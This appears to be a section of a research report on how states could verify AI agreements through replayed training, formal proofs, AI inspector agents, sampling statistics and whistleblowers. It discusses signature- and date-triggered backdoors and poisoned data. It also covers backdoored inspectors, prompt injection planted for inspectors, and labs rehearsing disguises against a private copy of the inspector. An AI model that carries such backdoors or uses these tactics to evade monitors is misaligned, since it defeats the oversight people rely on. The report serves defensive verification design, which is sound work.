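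In a replay, the verifier also has a better standard of comparison than in the general problem, where nobody may know exactly how a clean version of the model would behave. The verifier can require the model's intermediate values to match as well as its answers, so a program that secretly swapped in another model would have to reproduce the declared model's internal calculations.

Replaying random samples can miss a deception that affects only a few steps. For example, a lab could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one, and the records would look wrong only at the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a low-compute test of every segment. They also want the verifier to be able to confirm that the starting weights and the order of the data were random. That would defeat attacks that need data in a particular order, and it should also prevent the tampering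 that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The verifier could also check whether each saved version of the model has memorised the data it saw most recently, as a model in real training would.

Researchers have done only limited testing of these checks. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on rules of thumb and that someone could invent an attack that satisfies them all.

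### Why the code should look like gradient descent

A replay can also match when the code doesn't do what the lab claims. Suppose the lab's "training" program just copies finished weights that the lab has hidden in the data, without training anything. The verifier would run the program and get exactly the declared result.

Baker and colleagues would prevent this by requiring training code to have the form of gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the model's errors. In slightly simplified form, each step must satisfy

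gᵢ = ∇_W L(f_Wᵢ(Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ).

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights at step i and Xᵢ for the batch of data. The model f processes the batch, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. The gradient gᵢ shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser's update rule u turns the gradients so far into a change in the weights.

The lab has to divide its code into separate functions that match these parts. The verifier runs each function in isolation and passes it only the values that the formula allows. Since the update rule receives gradients but never the data, it can't copy weights out of the data. The verifier can check the gradients by recalculating them with a different function that it knows to be correct. It can also limit the length of the update rule, for example to 10,000 characters of Python. The main hiding place left is the code for f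 and L, so an inspector agent can concentrate on that. A lab that finds this format too slow could also submit a faster version, and the verifier would check that the two give similar results.

This would seriously hinder the lab with the banned optimiser, because the optimiser would have to appear in a few pages of isolated code. But any new method that uses only gradients would fit the format, even a banned one, so the inspector would still have to judge whether the method was prohibited.

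The format doesn't stop poisoned data either, since honest gradient descent on 250 poisoned documents could still produce a backdoored model. But the format does limit what kind of backdoor the lab can plant. A lab that can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers has to work mainly through the data, and Kaneko's result suggests that a rule learned only from labels can't be cryptographically hidden. The lab might get around this by designing training inputs around a secret key or hiding something in the code for f.

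### Where checking the past stops working

Dormant backdoors matter for the many rules that concern what a model will do, but not for rules about what a lab has already done. Suppose an agreement allows a lab to release a model only after tests show that it refuses to help with weapons. The lab trains the model to refuse unless the request contains a valid signature. The model passes every test, and a replay confirms that the lab reported the results correctly. But the verifier still doesn't know how the model will respond to a signed request after release.

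A backdoor's trigger can also be a date. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents behaved correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year, so an inspector who checked logs from before then would have found nothing wrong.

The verifier can reduce the gap by continuing to sample logs after release, since each day's use supplies more known inputs. The sample will probably include some scam letters if the lab uses its backdoor thousands of times to write them, but it will probably miss a single use to obtain a weapon design. A backdoor in the declared weights also causes no mismatch when the verifier replays a logged query, so the inspector has to recognise the answer itself as a violation. Sampling and replay don't work for copies of the model that run outside the monitored data centres, because those copies leave no logs for the verifier.

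### What formal verification can rule out

Formal verification, unlike sampling, can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Someone writes a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do, and proves that the program satisfies it. An ordinary program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof. The checker doesn't interpret comments, so text planted for an inspector agent has no effect on it.

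In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described formal verification as a challenging field that could severely constrain how engineers write code. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel had earlier taken 20 person-years. AI has since made proofs much less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. One kind of proof shows that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

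These proofs apply to compiled code, the version that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A compiler could insert a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a widely used processor family that is harder to model than the simpler RISC-V design.

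A backdoor doesn't have to cause a memory error, however. Code that switches to a safer model during tests may never crash, so a proof that it can't crash would be correct but wouldn't reveal the switch. The parties would need a different specification, such as "every request goes to the model with the declared hash." *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a proof covers only its own specification and model of the program. It argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing good specifications and models.

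Formal verification can help rule out backdoors in the code around a model, but not in what the model has learned. A proof needs a specification, and two states could plausibly agree on one for the software that loads the model and passes requests to it. Agreeing on one for the weights would be far harder, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "never helps with a cyberattack" that a proof could use.

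Errors can also occur in software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding large numbers of test inputs to a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof language. The verified program depended on that runtime.

### Backdoors in the inspector itself

The inspector agent's own model could also contain a backdoor. If the prover's government helped train it, the inspector might return "compliant" whenever a file contains a valid signature. The signature would be easy to disguise because code is full of random-looking strings, such as hashes and test keys. It would also be harder to detect than a prompt injection, which has to persuade the model and may leave a suspicious sentence for a detector to find.

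Publishing the inspector's weights wouldn't solve this, because finding a signature trigger is infeasible even for someone who has the weights. Attestation only proves which weights ran. The inspector's developer might not know about the backdoor, since someone could have put poisoned documents on the public web years before. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

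One defence doesn't require finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which can cancel the effect of a trigger made of small changes. This works only if the user knows roughly how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger to survive it. For an inspector that reads code, a rough equivalent would be to remove comments and rename variables before each reading. That would destroy a signature written in a comment, but not one encoded in the order of the functions.

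Two rival states could also each supply an inspector model and investigate when the verdicts differ. A lab might have a secret key to its own government's model, but it is unlikely to have one to the other side's. The states could instead train one inspector together, using random numbers from both sides and the same gradient descent format they require of labs. They would still need to check the training data for poisoned documents, and neither side could read all of it.

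## What inspector errors do to confidence in compliance

No verifier can read everything a large data centre produces, so it has to check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a share p of the recorded exchanges breaks the rule, and an inspector agent checks n of them. As with replayed answers, the chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the inspector recognises every violation it reads. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about

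3 / n.

After n clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that the violating share is no higher than about 3/n, whatever the size of the data centre. Cankaya calculates in an appendix that this upper limit is about 1% after 300 clean checks, 0.1% after 3,000 and 0.03% after 10,000.

Cankaya applies this to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a declared computation gave a declared result without revealing the data. In the example, 200,000 AI chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and 100 chips dedicated to proofs prove about 11,000 of the answers. If no proof fails, the verifier can rule out that more than 0.028% of the answers are false, but as many as 4.8 million a day still could be.

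Like a replay, such a proof establishes only that the declared model produced the answer, even if the answer is a scam letter. An inspector has to judge the text itself, and it will miss some violations. If it misses a share m of them, each check exposes a violation with probability p(1 − m) instead of p, and the limit rises to

3 / (n(1 − m)).

| Share of violations missed | Highest violating share after 3,000 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a limit of 0.1% |
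|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 300,000 |
| All | No limit | No number is enough |

An inspector that misses half of all violations is still useful, because the verifier can compensate by checking twice as many exchanges. Even at the detection rates of 12% to 18% that Cloudflare measured on its largest scripts, the verifier would need to check only about six to eight times as many.

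### A trick that works every time

The formula gives the right limit only if m is the inspector's miss rate on the violations that the lab actually commits. Suppose the verifier tests its inspector on 1,000 known violations, with 100 disguised in each of ten ways. The inspector catches every violation in nine of the groups and none in the tenth. Its measured miss rate is 10%, so 3,000 clean checks seem to limit the violating share to 0.11%. But if the lab uses the tenth disguise every time, m is 1, and even three million clean checks would not limit the violating share at all.

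Rereading files doesn't help when a disguise fools the inspector every time. If the inspector missed 10% of violations at random, three readings would all miss a given violation only 0.1% of the time. But if it misses 10% because one disguise in ten always fools it, all three readings will miss that disguise. A sample with no detected violations therefore limits only the estimated rate of violations the inspector is known to catch, and testers can measure its catch rate only for disguises they have thought of.

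### A hundred false alarms a day

At 11,000 checks a day, an inspector that wrongly flags 1% of compliant exchanges raises about 110 false alarms a day, or 40,000 a year. If one exchange in 10,000 really breaks the rule, a day's sample contains 1.1 violations on average. An inspector that catches 90% of violations will raise about one true alarm, so the share of alarms that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 110) ≈ 0.9%.

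For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 11,000.

False alarms also undermine the sampling result, which requires a clean sample. With 110 of them a day, no sample is clean until somebody has investigated every alarm. A verifier who merely counted alarms might notice an unusual rise, but chance alone moves the daily count by about 10 in either direction. An extra 20 alarms would look like a bad day, yet they could come from a violating share of

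20 / (11,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2%.

That is nearly seven times the limit a clean sample of the same size would give. Adding up the alarms over several months would narrow the uncertainty, but only if the false-alarm rate stayed the same while the lab's customers and products changed.

Cankaya worries that a lab could cheat and pass off the resulting alarm as a malfunction, which would make the inspector less of a deterrent. But if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. The draft calls for tests to find what causes false alarms, and for an agreed series of investigations that disclose more at each stage until they establish either error or malice. It doesn't specify the stages.

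Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, require a cryptographic protocol to be "detection accurate", which means that it almost never accuses an honest party. Otherwise, a party caught cheating could claim that the protocol was at fault. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the honest party can use to prove the cheating to a judge, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party.

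A missing file or a mismatched hash could support such a certificate. An inspector's verdict is weaker evidence, because a signature on the word "false" proves only that the model returned that word. The inspector's false-alarm rate of 1% also falls far short of detection accuracy.

### Appeals against an alarm

The signed-plan prototype lets a lab appeal an alarm. Its designers reason that if an alarm is false, some fact must show it, and the lab has every reason to produce that fact. For example, the inspector might mistake the name of an internal product for that of a public figure, and a second question could confirm the error. Both sides sign the wording of an appeal, so neither can use it to extract data or widen the inquiry. The designers argue that a verifier with this process can use a more sensitive inspector, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

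Appeals should work well when the inspector has misread a fact. They will work less well for disputed judgements, such as whether an unfamiliar optimiser counts as a new invention, because no single fact settles them. A lab facing 110 false alarms a day would also have to automate its appeals, and each answer would release a little more information.

A guilty lab can appeal too. If the same open model decides the appeal, the lab can rehearse both its violation and its excuse against that model. A different inspector, or a person working inside the sealed environment, should therefore decide at least some appeals. Appeals can't correct a false clear, since the lab has no reason to contest one.

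### When the risk of exposure deters cheating

An inspector that misses some violations may still discourage a lab from committing them. Aumann and Lindell had in mind businesses, politicians and diplomats who might cheat but can't accept the embarrassment of being caught. In their definition, if a party's strategy has probability s of cheating successfully, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × s, where ε is called the deterrence factor. They relate detection to s because a party that cheats only 1% of the time can't be caught cheating more than 1% of the time.

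Cankaya states the resulting condition for an agreement between states. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

This version assumes that the cheater keeps its gain after being caught. If it loses the gain, a smaller chance of detection is enough. Aumann and Lindell define both cases and compare the first to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest.

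| Cost of exposure | Detection needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Detection needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | 11% | 10% |
| Equal to the gain | 100% | 50% |
| Half the gain | Even certain detection isn't enough | 67% |

The middle column fits a ban on AI research better, because a lab can't unlearn a training method. It also shows a limit of deterrence, since there may be no penalty large enough to deter a government that expects a decisive military lead from cheating.

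The more often a covert adversary cheats, the more likely it is to be caught, and one exposure is enough to ruin its plan. An inspector that checks 11,000 of 17 billion requests a day reads about one in 1.5 million. If it catches 90% of the violations it reads, a lab that has its model write ten million scam letters in a day has a better than 99% chance of triggering at least one true alarm. The chance falls to 44% for a million letters, and to less than one in a million for a single request for a weapon design. Even if a true alarm is triggered, the verifier would have to pick it out from about 110 false ones.

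### Attacks rehearsed in private

These figures assume that every violation runs the same risk of detection. Aumann and Lindell prove a minimum risk for their protocols, even against cheats who know exactly how the protocols work. In one version, the first party prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and the second party opens nine at random to check that they are correct. If the first party tampers with one copy, that copy has a one in ten chance of staying closed, however much practice the first party has had.

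Nobody has a similar proof for a language model's judgement. Aumann and Lindell warn that if honest parties rely on a known test to recognise dishonest messages, a cheat may find a way around it. Cankaya acknowledges that a prover could secretly test attacks on replicas of the whole system and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

Rehearsing against a copy of the inspector can remove most of the deterrence. An inspector that catches nine of ten disguises would deter almost any lab that had to choose one blindly. But a lab with its own copy needs at most ten trials to find the disguise that works, and then its risk from that inspector is zero. The verifier therefore has to use the chance of detecting the best disguise the lab can find in the condition, because the average detection rate over known attacks may be much too high.

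Cankaya replies that the prover would still have to defeat every layer of defence at once each time it cheated. This reply is good when the lab can't rehearse against some of the layers, such as an inspector drawn at random after the lab commits to its files, a secret detector, or a later model that rereads the records. If the lab believes that a later model has a 15% chance of exposing it, and the loss from exposure would be nine times the gain from cheating, it should expect to lose more than it gains by cheating, even if it is certain to fool today's inspector.

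### Why more inspectors may not help

The verifier could also have several inspectors read each file. If each one independently missed 10% of violations, two would both miss 1%, and three would all miss 0.1%. But separately built systems often fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

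Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a model of such failures to AI auditors. Some faults escape every auditor for a shared reason, with probability γ. Otherwise, each auditor misses the fault separately, with probability q. The chance that a fault escapes all k auditors is

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ.

As k grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving a chance of γ. The table shows this chance when each auditor alone would miss 10% of faults. Panels come close to it with only three or four auditors.

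| What the auditors have in common | Chance that all of them miss a fault, however many there are |
|---|---|
| The same model and tools | 9.0% |
| Different versions of a model, with shared tools | 7.0% |
| Models and tools from different vendors | 4.6% |
| No shared model, plus a conventional program for the most important checks | 0.5% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of the values behind these figures rather than measuring them. The remaining chances are also upper limits. The same assumptions about pairs of auditors fit a model in which some faults are harder to spot than others. In that model, nine auditors from different vendors would together miss 0.94% of faults instead of 4.64%, and the figure would keep falling as the panel grew. For prompt injection, the model that gives 4.64% seems more realistic, because a planted instruction that works on a whole family of models defeats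 every inspector from that family.

The 4.6% has some measurement behind it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

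9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Some of the shared error may come from sentences that people also find ambiguous. Nobody was trying to deceive the models in this test, whereas a prover would look for the errors they share.

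Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that among 17 models that process images and text, errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to correct than an auditor from the same family did.

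A better method is to measure which models make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen for measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. A verifier could choose its inspectors similarly, by planting known violations in test files and recording which ones each model missed.

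The verifier also has to decide what to do when the inspectors disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A verifier that investigated every alarm from any inspector would discard fewer correct warnings than one that followed the majority. But if nine inspectors each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, together they would flag 8.6% of compliant exchanges, or about 950 a day.

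If every inspector makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) both point out. A unanimous clean verdict can therefore be weak evidence of compliance.

Inspectors can also share an error because they receive the same incomplete input, whatever models they use. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked 3,413 web addresses and found that 74 had returned exactly the maximum amount of data its software would accept. The software had probably cut those pages short. Ten inspectors that received the same shortened file would all miss a violation in the missing part, and so would a conventional program. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the reading was complete and what it left out.

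They also use their model to compare ways of organising an audit. An outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family reports as few as 8.9% of the faults that the company's AI missed, depending on the type of fault. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records reports at least 51.6%. The numbers depend on the assumed values, but a verifier that sends in its own staff gains little if the staff use the same model that the lab used to write its code.

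### Evidence from hardware and people

Evidence that doesn't depend on a language model tends to fail for different reasons than evidence that does. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

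Hardware evidence fills a gap in the sampling result, which covers only recorded exchanges. If a lab's chips draw more power than its declared work requires, the lab may be running something it didn't record. A comment in a file can't change a power reading, but these measurements are imprecise and don't show what a computation was for. Baker and colleagues also think provers will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers solve several open problems.

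People can report the purpose of an activity as well as the activity itself. The published contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could see some of what their employer had told the verifier and meet the verifier's representatives regularly in person. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and offer rewards. Inconsistent answers in interviews might expose a violation even if nobody meant to reveal it. Intelligence agencies can work without the prover's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them.

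Baker and colleagues point out that people can also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks. Somebody has to write the text that fools the inspector, test it on a private copy and put it in the files, and anyone who knows about this could talk. However, a government could restrict the work to a few vetted and closely watched people, and a prompt injection may need fewer accomplices than a tampered chip. The number of potential witnesses will also shrink as AI takes over more engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A lab could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the plan.

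Even unreliable sources can restore deterrence when the inspector fails completely. Suppose a whistleblower, an interview and an intelligence agency each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

well above the 11% needed when exposure costs nine times the gain. Nobody has measured these chances for AI agreements, and they wouldn't be fully independent, since a small and loyal team would make all three sources less effective.

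A tip can also make the inspector's alarms more informative. In a random sample where one exchange in 10,000 breaks the rule, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. If an informant directs the verifier to a group of files in which one in ten breaks the rule, the same inspector's alarms are real in

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%

of cases. A clean verdict on those files needs more caution. If the informant said that the lab had planted text to fool the inspector, a clean verdict is what the verifier should expect whether or not the files comply. The verifier would then need an inspector that the lab couldn't have practised on, or a person to read the files inside the sealed environment.
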